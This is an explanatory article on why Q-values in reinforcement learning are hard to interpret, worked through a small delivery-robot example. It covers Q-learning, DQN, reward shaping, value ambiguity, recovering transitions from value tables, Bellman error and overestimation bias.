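# Why Q-values are hard to interpret, and how value functions can be made explainable

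## What a Q-value is and how Q-learning computes it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In value-based methods, the agent estimates how much reward will follow in the long run from each available action. This estimate is called the action's Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest one.

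An agent uses Q-values to choose its actions. Each Q-value is a single number on a scale that the designer of the rewards chose, so someone who reads "4.4" cannot tell which events the agent's prediction depends on, when they should happen, or how likely they are. Explainable reinforcement learning studies problems of this kind. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews over 250 papers and finds no consensus on how to classify them. To judge any method in this field, one needs to know what a Q-value is and how the agent computes it.

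### States, actions, rewards and returns

Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ that gives the average immediate reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state.

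The example throughout is a small delivery problem. A robot with a parcel starts in state S and has two actions. "Bridge" takes it to state B, from which its next move either delivers the parcel (+10, with probability 0.9) or ends in a fall (−20, with probability 0.1). "Road" takes it to state R1, then to R2, and from there to a certain delivery (+10). Every move also adds −1 to the reward, so a move that delivers brings +9, a move that ends in a fall brings −21, and any other move brings −1. Delivery and fall both end the run. In B, R1 and R2, the only action is to continue.

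The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards with each one multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ once for every step of delay:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value used here, a trip by road has the return −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 9 = 5.39. Without discounting, the return would be 7. Discounting makes early rewards count for more than late ones, and it keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

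### Values and the Bellman equations

The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would do on average in that state.

All of these could in principle come from averaging many complete runs. The Bellman equation offers a shorter route, since it ties each value to the values one step later. For a fixed policy it reads

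$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

For the best possible policy, the average over the policy's actions gives way to a maximum:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

The second equation holds because an agent that already knew the optimal values of everything it could do at the next step would do best now by picking the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted next value. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, concede that this definition looks circular but point out that it is well defined, because there is only one set of optimal Q-values even though there may be several optimal policies.

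In the delivery problem no state can occur twice, so one can work backwards from the ends:

- V(R2) = −1 + 10 = 9
- V(R1) = −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1
- V(B) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 6
- Q(S, road) = −1 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 5.39
- Q(S, bridge) = −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4

The road is the greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value, and V(S) under the optimal policy is 5.39, so the advantage of the bridge is −0.99. If the robot instead chose by coin toss at S, V(S) would be 4.895 and the advantages would be +0.495 for the road and −0.495 for the bridge. The two Q-values would not change, because the robot makes no further choices after leaving S. In most tasks the agent does make further choices, so a Q-value depends on how it will behave later.

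### Q-learning

The calculation above used the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the whole map. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does without them. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, fills it with starting values (zeros, say), and corrects one entry after every move. If it took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and arrived in $s'$, it first works out a target,

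$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

and then moves the old entry part of the way towards it:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,y.$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the target $y$. The target is one sample of the right-hand side of the optimal Bellman equation. Only the reward $r$ in this target is observed. The rest comes from another entry in the same table, which may be inaccurate. Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping.

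Q-learning is model-free, since the agent never estimates the transition probabilities. It is also off-policy, because the target uses the value of the greedy next action even if the agent takes a different one. This matters because an agent that always acted greedily on early estimates might never try the better option. A common remedy is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy one otherwise.

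This example works through the update by hand, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and every entry starting at zero. On its first trip the robot takes the road. The move out of S brings −1 and leads to R1, whose entry is still 0, so Q(S, road) becomes 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. The entry for R1 becomes −0.5 in the same way. The last move brings +9 and ends the run, so the entry for R2 rises to 4.5. On a second trip by road, the target for Q(S, road) is −1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −1.45, and the entry falls to −0.975.

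| Deliveries by road | Q(S, road) | Q(R1, on) | Q(R2, on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | −0.975 | 1.275 | 6.75 |
| 3 | −0.414 | 3.175 | 7.875 |
| 4 | 0.722 | 4.631 | 8.438 |
| Exact value | 5.39 | 7.1 | 9 |

After two successful deliveries, then, the agent's estimate for the road is lower than before it had ever moved. The reward of the delivery travels back one state per trip, and it has not yet reached S. The bridge, which the robot has never tried, still stands at 0 and is the greedy action. (It was already the greedy action after the first delivery, so the second trip by road can only have been exploration.)

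The value −0.975 is the exact optimal value of a card game that Watkins and Dayan describe in their convergence proof, rather than the worth of the road. Each card records one move the agent has made, with its state, action, reward, next state and learning rate. The cards are stacked in order, with the latest on top and the starting values at the bottom. To take an action in a state, the player goes down the deck to the latest card that matches both, and tosses a coin that comes up heads with a probability equal to the learning rate on that card. On heads, the player collects the reward, moves to the next state on the card, and continues with only the cards beneath it. On tails, the player throws the card away and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom receives the starting value, and the game ends. Watkins and Dayan prove that, at every moment, all the entries in the agent's table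 are the exact optimal values of this game.

Playing the game with the six cards from the two deliveries shows where −0.975 comes from. A player who leaves S by the second trip's card has only the first trip's three cards left. To move on from R1, the player must go past the R2 card, which pays 9, so that card is gone when the player reaches R2. No play that starts with the road collects the delivery payoff, and the expected payoff of starting with the road is exactly −0.975. So a half-learned Q-value is the correct value of a game built from the agent's history and its starting values.

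As experience accumulates, the card game comes to resemble the real task, and the table converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1. Watkins and Dayan assume that rewards are bounded, that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that the learning rates for each pair of state and action add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The last condition makes the steps large enough to overcome any starting value, but eventually small enough for chance to average out. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet it, but a constant 0.5 does not. A constant 0.5 does no harm on the road, where nothing is random, but at the bridge, if the entry for B were exactly 6, a single fall would change it to 6 + 0.5 × (−21 − 6) = −7.5.

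The proof also assumes a look-up table, and Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations.

### From a table to a network

The delivery problem needs a table of five entries, but a table for a video game would need far more than any computer could hold, and the agent would rarely see the same screen twice. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN. The network takes in the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels (28,224 numbers in total), and outputs one Q-value for each available action (between 4 and 18, depending on the game). A single pass therefore gives the agent all the Q-values it has to compare. They used the same design and settings for all seven games they tried, and the agent beat earlier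 methods on six and a human expert on three.

Training minimises the squared gap between the network's output and the familiar target:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights being trained and $\theta^-$ for an older version of them that is held fixed. In the variant of DQN that the same group published in 2015, a second copy of the network, called the target network, holds the older weights and is updated only periodically. Without it, each change to $\theta$ would also shift the target that the network is trained to match.

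The other addition is the replay buffer. The agent stores each move as a record of state, action, reward and next state, and trains on random batches of these records instead of only the latest move. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and drew 32 records at a time. They give three reasons for using the buffer. First, the agent can learn from each record more than once. Second, random draws break up runs of consecutive records, which closely resemble each other. Third, the training data no longer change sharply with the agent's current behaviour. Without the buffer, an agent that has come to favour moving left would train mostly on what happens on the left of the screen.

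Because scores differ so much between games, Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards during training, turning every positive reward into +1 and every negative one into −1. They note that the agent then cannot distinguish large rewards from small ones. Clipping the rewards in the delivery problem would give Q(S, road) = −1.09 and Q(S, bridge) = −0.28, and the robot would take the bridge, since a fall would now carry the same penalty as an ordinary step. Q-values from an agent trained this way predict clipped reward, so they may rank actions differently from the displayed score.

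A network also uses the same weights for all states, so correcting one Q-value changes many others, which introduces errors that an exact table does not have.

### What it would mean to explain a decision

In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) compare two ways a robot could explain to a bystander why it turned left. It could cite the Q-value of going left, −0.181, or a 73.6% probability of reaching the goal. The Q-value may be accurate, and may well be the highest available, but it means nothing to a person who does not know the reward function. Cruz and colleagues argue that Q-values are meaningful in terms of rewards, but not necessarily in terms of the problem the robot is there to solve. They also find it unsatisfactory to say that an action maximises future reward, because this is true of every greedy action in every state and so cannot explain any particular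 one. A probability of success is much easier to understand, and they obtain it from records of past runs, from a second learned prediction, or from a transformation of the Q-value itself. However, it is a different quantity from the one the agent maximises.

The bystander's "why" can also be a question about the input or about outcomes. The bystander may want to know which part of the camera image, or which sensor reading, pushed the value up or down. Cruz and colleagues found that most earlier work on explaining robots focused on the input in this way. Or the bystander may want to know what the agent expects to happen if it turns left. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) separates the two questions, since a person who has learned which kinds of reward the agent expects may still want to know what in the input led it to expect them.

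People often want to know why an agent chose one action over another, such as left instead of right. According to *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), "why" and "why not" are the questions people most want answered, and answering either with a full list of causes can overwhelm them. A contrastive explanation can be shorter. For the robot in state S, it has to explain the gap of 0.99 between road and bridge, and it can leave out anything that contributes equally to both.

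Explanations can be post hoc or intrinsic, a distinction Saulières also draws. A post hoc method explains an agent that has already been trained in the ordinary way, for example by probing its network or training a second, more readable model to imitate its choices. Because this explanation is separate from the agent, somebody has to check that it matches what the agent computes. An intrinsic method builds the agent so that its decisions can be inspected from the start, for example as a set of rules or as several separate, named predictions. The explanation is then part of the computation, but this constrains how the agent learns, and perhaps how well.

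That check has a strict version for contrastive explanations. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) calls an explanation sound if its weighted parts add up exactly to the difference between the two Q-values, and treats a sound explanation as a certificate of the agent's preference. An explanation of the robot's choice would be missing something if its parts added up to 0.7, and would include something that played no role if they added up to 1.5.

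A sound explanation is easy to produce if soundness is the only requirement, because the Bellman equation already provides one. Both first moves have a reward of −1, so the rewards contribute 0 to the difference in Q-values. The road leads to a state with value 7.1 and the bridge to one with value 6, which contributes 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. These parts add up exactly to the difference, but a bystander given this explanation would still not know about the fall.

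## What a single Q-value leaves out

The Bellman explanation of the robot's choice omits the fall because it starts from V(B) = 6, which already includes the fall's effect. Better training would not fix this, because even exact Q-values, such as 5.39 and 4.4, leave out most of what a person would want to know.

### One number for several outcomes

A robot that takes the bridge either delivers or falls on its second move. Delivery has probability 0.9 and gives a return of −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. A fall has probability 0.1 and gives −1 + 0.9 × (−21) = −19.9. The Q-value is the average of the two:

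$$Q(S,\text{bridge}) = 0.9 \times 7.1 + 0.1 \times (-19.9) = 4.4.$$

The bridge's Q-value of 4.4 is an average over good trips and disastrous ones, and no single trip has that return. Every trip by road has a return of exactly 5.39, because nothing on the road is random. The Q-values alone don't show this difference.

Many other bridges would have the same Q-value. For it to be 4.4, the final reward only has to average 7 before the cost of the move:

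| What follows B | Average final reward | Q(S, bridge) |
|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.9, −20 with probability 0.1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| +10 with probability 0.95, −50 with probability 0.05 | 7 | 4.4 |
| +10 with probability 0.7, nothing with probability 0.3 | 7 | 4.4 |
| +7 for certain | 7 | 4.4 |

An agent that maximises expected return ranks these four bridges equally, though the robot's owner would probably prefer some to others. Distributional methods, which learn the spread of returns as well as their average, would distinguish between the four.

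A Q-value also combines delay and risk without distinguishing them. The delivery reward contributes 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the road's Q-value, because it arrives on the third move and is discounted twice. It also contributes 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 to the bridge's Q-value, where one 0.9 is the discount and the other is the probability of getting across. One extra step of waiting and a 10% chance of failure therefore reduce the reward's contribution by the same amount. The robot prefers the road only because of the remaining rewards. Move penalties lower the road's Q-value by 0.81 more than the bridge's, while the risk of a fall lowers the bridge's by 1.8. The two Q-values show only the net difference of 0.99.

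### Why the level is partly arbitrary

Doubling every reward in the delivery task, to +20 for the delivery, −40 for the fall and −2 for each move, would double every Q-value. The road would be worth 10.78 and the bridge 8.8, but the robot would behave exactly as before. Multiplying the rewards by any other positive constant would also scale the Q-values without changing the behavior, so the gap of 0.99 has no meaning without the scale of the rewards. Adding a constant to every reward can change the behavior in a task that ends, because longer routes add the constant more times. If the reward for each move were −3 instead of −1, the road would be worth −0.03 and the bridge 0.6, and the robot would take the bridge.

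Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of harmless changes. They studied reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. Shaping can go wrong. Klassen's (2016) slides on their work, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

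The remedy is to assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, and to add to the reward of every move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Whatever the agent gains by entering a state it pays back on leaving, so riding in circles earns nothing extra. To see what this does to the Q-values, write the reward as $R(s,a,s')$, take the optimal Bellman equation, subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right:

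$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

The last $\Phi(s')$ can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every $a'$. Now define $Q'(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, and the line becomes

$$Q'(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + F(s,s') + \gamma\max_{a'}Q'(s',a')\Big].$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation of the shaped task, meaning the task with the extra rewards. The equation has only one solution, so $Q'$ is the optimal Q-function of the shaped task. Shaping subtracts the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, from the Q-value of every action in a state, so the order of the actions stays the same. Klassen notes that the identity also holds for the values of any fixed policy.

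Suppose the designer sets Φ(S) = 6 and all other potentials to 0. The first move now brings −1 − 6 = −7, and

- Q'(S, road) = −7 + 0.9 × 7.1 = −0.61
- Q'(S, bridge) = −7 + 0.9 × 6 = −1.6

The robot still takes the road, whose Q-value is still higher by 0.99, and still delivers every parcel. A person who saw only these Q-values might conclude that either action leads to a loss. If the designer instead set each state's potential to its optimal value, the Q-values at S would be 0 and −0.99, which are the two actions' advantages.

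The result requires that the potential depend only on the state and that $F$ use the agent's own discount factor. The potential must also be zero in final states, because the agent never leaves them and so the potential added on entry is never subtracted. A potential of 20 on the fallen state would raise the bridge's Q-value by 0.81 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.62, enough to make the robot choose the bridge. Without discounting, Klassen also requires that every policy reach the end with probability 1.

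Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the rewards, apart from a positive linear transformation, may make the resulting policy suboptimal. For a given task, more changes keep the optimal policies the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out all of them, and some also alter the gaps between actions. In the delivery problem, the Q-value of the bridge is 6.2 − 0.09 × (penalty for a fall), and the robot prefers the road whenever the penalty is more than 9. It would behave the same way with a penalty of 10 or 1,000, though at 1,000 the bridge's Q-value would be −83.8.

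Potentials can also change which of two states has the higher value. In the original task, B has a value of 6 and S has a value of 5.39. If Φ(B) = 6 and all other potentials are 0, the value of B falls to 0 and that of S stays at 5.39. A map that colours each state by its value could therefore look quite different for two robots that always act alike.

Starting Q-values can produce the same offset as shaping. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose Q-values start at the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. For example, suppose one robot starts with 6 for both actions at S and gets the ordinary rewards, while another starts with 0 and gets the shaped rewards. After one trip by road with a learning rate of 0.5, both robots' Q-values for the road have fallen by 3.5, to 2.5 and −3.5, so they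 are still 6 apart.

### The value ambiguity theorem

Anyone with the map of the delivery task can look up what the Q-value of 4.4 leaves out. For a trained agent, we would like to recover the expected future from the Q-values themselves. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that no general method can do this. They call the Q-value a bottleneck because it measures how good an action is without recording how or why. They want to recover the agent's implicit estimate of how likely each future state is, given the present state, the action and the policy. According to their theorem, no post hoc method can recover this estimate if the task has more than one optimal policy.

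The proof uses a small task without discounting or chance. A run starts in state s0, where "up" leads to s1 and "down" leads to s2, both with reward 0. The second move ends the run. In s1, going up pays 2 and going down pays 1. In s2 the payments are the other way round. The agent can therefore collect 2 by going up twice or by going down twice, and

$$Q^*(s_0,\text{up}) = Q^*(s_0,\text{down}) = V^*(s_0) = 2.$$

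Nobody can tell from the value 2 alone which of the two routes the agent expects to follow. Yau and colleagues conclude that it is useless to train a model to predict an agent's future from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar Q-values. They also conclude that one cannot answer the contrastive question of which future states would differ if the agent chose another action.

Such ties occur in trained agents. In Taxi, a standard test task in which the agent picks up a passenger on a grid and drives to a destination, Yau and colleagues found a state where the best and second-best actions belonged to different but equally good routes. They could see this because they had recorded the agent's expected future visits during training in what they call a belief map.

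However, the example shows only that one number, V(s0), is compatible with two futures, which is less than the theorem's wording suggests. Someone with the map and all the Q-values could easily answer the contrastive question, because "up" leads to s1, where the greedy action is up again, and "down" leads to s2, where it is down. They would not know only how the agent breaks the tie at s0. In a large task, a tie in some remote part also wouldn't affect the explanation of a choice that never leads there. The proof rules out a method that uses values alone and is right in every task, but it leaves open how much one can recover where there are no ties.

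### Recovering the next state from the whole table

Quite a lot, under the right conditions. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranges the Bellman equation to solve for the value of the next state:

$$V(s') = \frac{Q(s,a) - r(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

For the road, this gives (5.39 + 1) / 0.9 = 7.1. Only state R1 has that value, so the road must lead to R1. The next step gives (7.1 + 1) / 0.9 = 9, which is the value of R2. From R2, the result is (9 − 9) / 0.9 = 0, so the run then ends. The Q-table, the rewards and the discount factor are enough to reconstruct the whole route without a map.

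Adamczyk assumes that the world is deterministic, that the rewards and discount factor are known, and that no two states have the same value. If the values of any two states differ by at least δ, the method tolerates errors in the values of up to δ / (2/γ + 2), or about 0.14 in the delivery problem. In a test on a 5-by-5 grid with random rewards, it identified every next state correctly when the values were precise enough.

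It fails when states have the same value. In the task from the ambiguity proof, the calculation for "up" gives (2 − 0) / 1 = 2, and both s1 and s2 have that value. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives a more common case, a maze with a reward only at the goal. The value of a square there depends only on its distance from the goal, so all squares at the same distance have the same value. Final states, including "delivered" and "fallen", always have a value of 0 because nothing follows them.

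Letcher and colleagues also prove that, in a deterministic task with finitely many states, almost all reward functions produce no such ties, so the exact Q-values for a single goal identify every transition. Adding a little random noise to the rewards is enough to ensure this. But the simple rewards that designers like to write, such as 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, often do produce ties.

Random transitions are a harder problem because the calculation then gives only the average value of the next states. The road's 7.1 could come from R1 alone, or from a road that leads to R2 with probability 0.37 and to B with probability 0.63, since 0.37 × 9 + 0.63 × 6 is about 7.1. In the second case, the robot could fall on either route, but its Q-values at S would still be 5.39 and 4.4.

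Q-values for a second goal would distinguish the two worlds. Suppose the robot had also learned to predict a reward of 1 for a fall and 0 for everything else. The road's value for this goal would be 0 in the original world and about 0.057 in the other. Letcher and colleagues show that in random worlds with finitely many states, Q-values for as many goals as there are states are generally enough to determine the transitions. Fewer may be enough in practice. On a grid of four rooms, they recovered the transitions almost perfectly with one goal when movement was deterministic, four when wind disturbed it, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. With only one goal, adding more policies or discount factors may not help. For any number of states from four upwards, they construct tasks where the Q-values for a single reward function, under every policy and discount factor, don't determine the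 transitions. Similarly, *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that fully recovering the transitions from policies requires the optimal policy for multiple goals.

The inversion requires known rewards. Without them, the road's 5.39 would fit a first move to R2 with a reward of −2.71, or a first move to B with a reward of −0.01. If the transitions are known instead, the rewards are still not fully determined. Skalse and colleagues prove that an exact Q-function and the transition probabilities together determine only the average reward of each action, not how that reward varies with the next state. If the reward were 8 for a delivery over the bridge and −2 for a fall, with the rewards on the road unchanged, the average final reward at the bridge would still be 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 2 = 7. Every entry in the Q-table would be the same, so even someone who knew the exact chance of a fall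 could not work out the reward for a fall from the table.

### What a simulator would restore

A simulator is a program that returns a next state and a reward for any state and action. With one, a person could start the robot at S, make it take the bridge, let it act greedily afterwards, and repeat this a thousand times. About 900 runs would end in a delivery and about 100 in a fall, all on the second move. The person could then recover the probabilities, the timing and the separate rewards behind 4.4. The simulator supplies the transitions that the Q-values lack, so the ambiguity theorem doesn't prevent this. The runs would also show how the agent breaks ties, provided the simulated agent uses the same rule as the real one.

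The runs show what will happen if the robot takes the bridge, though the robot's Q-value may not reflect those events. The Q-value agrees with the runs when it is exact and the simulator matches the task, but a half-trained agent's Q-values can be far off. In the worked example of Q-learning, Q(S, road) was −0.975 after the two deliveries by road. Simulated runs would have produced a return of 5.39 every time, which would not explain why the Q-value was negative.

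Yau and colleagues found such a mismatch in an agent that had learned blackjack from a small, fixed store of past moves. The agent stopped drawing cards too early because its belief map contained too many outcomes in which another card took it over 21. A simulator, by contrast, deals cards with the correct odds. They found another mismatch in cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The physics is deterministic, so repeated simulation from one starting point always gave the same run. But the agent received only a coarse version of the cart's position and the pole's angle, and its expectations were spread over many possible runs.

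### A consistency condition between values

The equation Q(S, road) = −1 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 5.39 requires only that values, rewards and transitions agree with one another. It does not identify any of them as the reason for the others, so it does not show that the robot reasoned from the reward of −1 and R1's value of 7.1 to a value of 5.39 for the road. Given the rewards and transitions, one can solve the equation for the Q-values, as Q-learning does from samples. Letcher and colleagues solve it for the transitions, given the Q-values and rewards, and they describe the two procedures as different ways of removing the same inconsistency. One can also solve it for the average rewards.

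When the robot chooses at S, it compares 5.39 with 4.4 and does not look up the value of R1. Successive estimates of that value went into the targets for Q(S, road) during training, but the Q-table keeps no record of those targets. If an engineer copied the finished table into a second robot that had never moved, the values would satisfy the Bellman equation just as well, and the second robot would take the road without ever having visited R1.

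The same caution applies to a world model extracted from an agent. *General agents contain world models* explicitly aims to prove that the agent has learned the real transitions to within some error, not to recover the subjective model that the agent uses to produce its actions. Likewise, we can calculate (5.39 + 1) / 0.9 = 7.1 and correctly identify R1 as the next state, but the robot may never have made that prediction.

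## Why learned Q-values are harder to read than exact ones

Learned Q-values omit as much as exact ones do, and they may also be wrong, like the robot's early estimate of −0.975 for the road. A network's values can still be far from exact when training ends. Checking them against the Bellman equation may not show how wrong they are. Only the exact values satisfy the equation in every state, but values that are badly wrong can come close to satisfying it.

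### Bellman error and value error

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied policy evaluation, the task of learning the Q-function $Q^\pi$ of a fixed policy. They distinguish two measures of how wrong a learned function $Q$ is. The value error is the distance from the true Q-value,

$$\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a),$$

and the Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation,

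$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma Q(s',a')\big].$$

An engineer can estimate the Bellman error from recorded moves. The value error usually can't be measured, because nobody knows the true Q-values.

To see how the two are related, replace $Q$ with $Q^\pi + \Delta$ in the second formula. The terms with $Q^\pi$ cancel, because $Q^\pi$ satisfies the Bellman equation, and what remains is

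$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big].$$

The Bellman error is therefore the value error now minus the discounted value error one step later. If both values are wrong in the same direction, most of the error cancels. With γ = 0.99, a function whose values are all 100 too high has a Bellman error of only 100 − 99 = 1. A function whose values are each off by 1, with a random sign, is a hundred times more accurate but has the same average absolute Bellman error. More generally, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when the average absolute Bellman error is 1, the average absolute value error can be anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

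Suppose every learned value in the delivery problem, where γ is 0.9, is 10 too high. The Bellman error is then only 1 for both actions at S and for the move out of R1, because the next value is also too high and cancels 9 of the 10. The error is 10 for the moves out of R2 and B, because the run ends there and there is no next value to cancel any of it. An engineer whose records lack these final moves would not see how large the mistake is.

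### What missing data hides

Fujimoto and colleagues show the effect of missing data with two states and a reward that is always 0, so every true value is 0. The data contain only one move, from s0 to s1. If the learned value is $C$ at s0 and $C/\gamma$ at s1, the Bellman error of that move is $C - \gamma \cdot C/\gamma = 0$, even though the value at s0 is wrong by $C$, which can be any size. Conversely, if the learned value is 0 at s0 and $-C/\gamma$ at s1, the value at s0 is correct but its Bellman error is $C$.

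The same gap in the data could make the robot choose the bridge. Suppose its records include the move from S to B but no move out of B, and the network outputs 8 for B instead of 6, which is what B would be worth if a fall carried no penalty. Then Q(S, bridge) = −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, which is higher than the road's 5.39, and every recorded move has a Bellman error of 0. The Bellman explanation of the robot's choice would still be sound, since 0.9 × (8 − 7.1) = 0.81 is the difference between 6.2 and 5.39. Soundness only guarantees that an explanation matches the learned values, which may be wrong.

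To find out how much this matters in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained expert policies for five simulated robots and compared three ways of learning their Q-functions:

- Bellman residual minimisation changes the values on both sides of the equation to make the Bellman error as small as possible.
- Fitted Q-evaluation holds the right-hand side fixed for a while and moves only the left-hand side towards it, as DQN does with its target network.
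- Monte Carlo estimation trains the network on observed returns and does not use the Bellman equation.

The physics and the policies were deterministic, so the researchers could calculate the Bellman error exactly. They estimated the true values by running the policy.

With a million moves from the expert policy itself, residual minimisation had the lowest Bellman error, followed by fitted Q-evaluation and then Monte Carlo. But residual minimisation typically had the highest value error. The difference grew when the data came from noisier versions of the policy, which left out some of the moves that the expert would make. These are the results for the simulated humanoid, with the mean squared Bellman error and with the value error as a fraction of the average true value:

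| Noise in the data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

At the highest noise level, residual minimisation had a Bellman error thousands of times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation, but its value error was six times larger. Fitted Q-evaluation was more accurate on every noisy dataset, for all five robots. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute this to its fixed targets. Residual minimisation can satisfy the Bellman equation by adjusting the value of a next state that has no data of its own, whereas fitted Q-evaluation relies on the network's generalisation to that state.

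The Bellman error has some use, because it correlated strongly with the value error among functions trained by the same method on the expert's own moves. But it can't show which of two differently trained networks is more accurate, and a low Bellman error doesn't mean that a particular Q-value is right.

### Why the maximum inflates values

Q-learning has a further source of error because its target contains the maximum over the next actions. Suppose a state has two actions that are both worth 0, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. Both estimates are −1 in one case out of four, and the higher one is +1 in the other three. The expected maximum is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, even though each estimate is right on average and the correct maximum is 0.

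Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this bias as a reason why Q-learning often failed with neural networks. If all $n$ actions in a state have the same true value and their errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high on average by

$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

With 18 actions and errors of up to 1, the upward bias from taking the maximum is 0.89 before discounting. The bias is largest when the actions are equally good, and it disappears when the best action is so far ahead that errors cannot change which action ranks first. Bootstrapping then carries the inflated value back to earlier states, where another maximum can add to it. In Thrun and Schwartz's simulated navigation task, one type of network often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the reward for reaching the goal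 was 1.

Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* shows that a table can have the same problem if the rewards are random. In its roulette experiment, the agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away with nothing. Almost every bet lost 5.3 cents on average, so the best choice was to walk away. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning with learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. These learning rates meet the condition in Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof, but the proof only covers the limit of infinite experience.

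The remedy in van Hasselt's paper is double Q-learning. The agent keeps two tables, A and B, and uses each move to update only one of them, chosen at random. When it updates A, it uses A to pick the best next action but takes that action's value from B:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\big).$$

If an action's value in A is too high by chance, its value in B is no more likely to be too high, because B has learned from different moves. In the example with two worthless actions, B's estimate of whichever action A picks is 0 on average.

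The remaining bias is downward, because A sometimes picks a worse action, which B then evaluates without bias. Suppose the robot starts one move before S, so the target for that move uses the best value at S, which is 5.39, and each estimate at S is off by +1 or −1 at random. The ordinary maximum would average 5.64, about 0.25 too high. In double Q-learning, A would pick the bridge, whose value is 4.4, in one case out of four, and B's estimate would average 0.75 × 5.39 + 0.25 × 4.4 = 5.14, about 0.25 too low. Double Q-learning is unbiased when all actions are equally good, which is where the ordinary maximum overestimates most.

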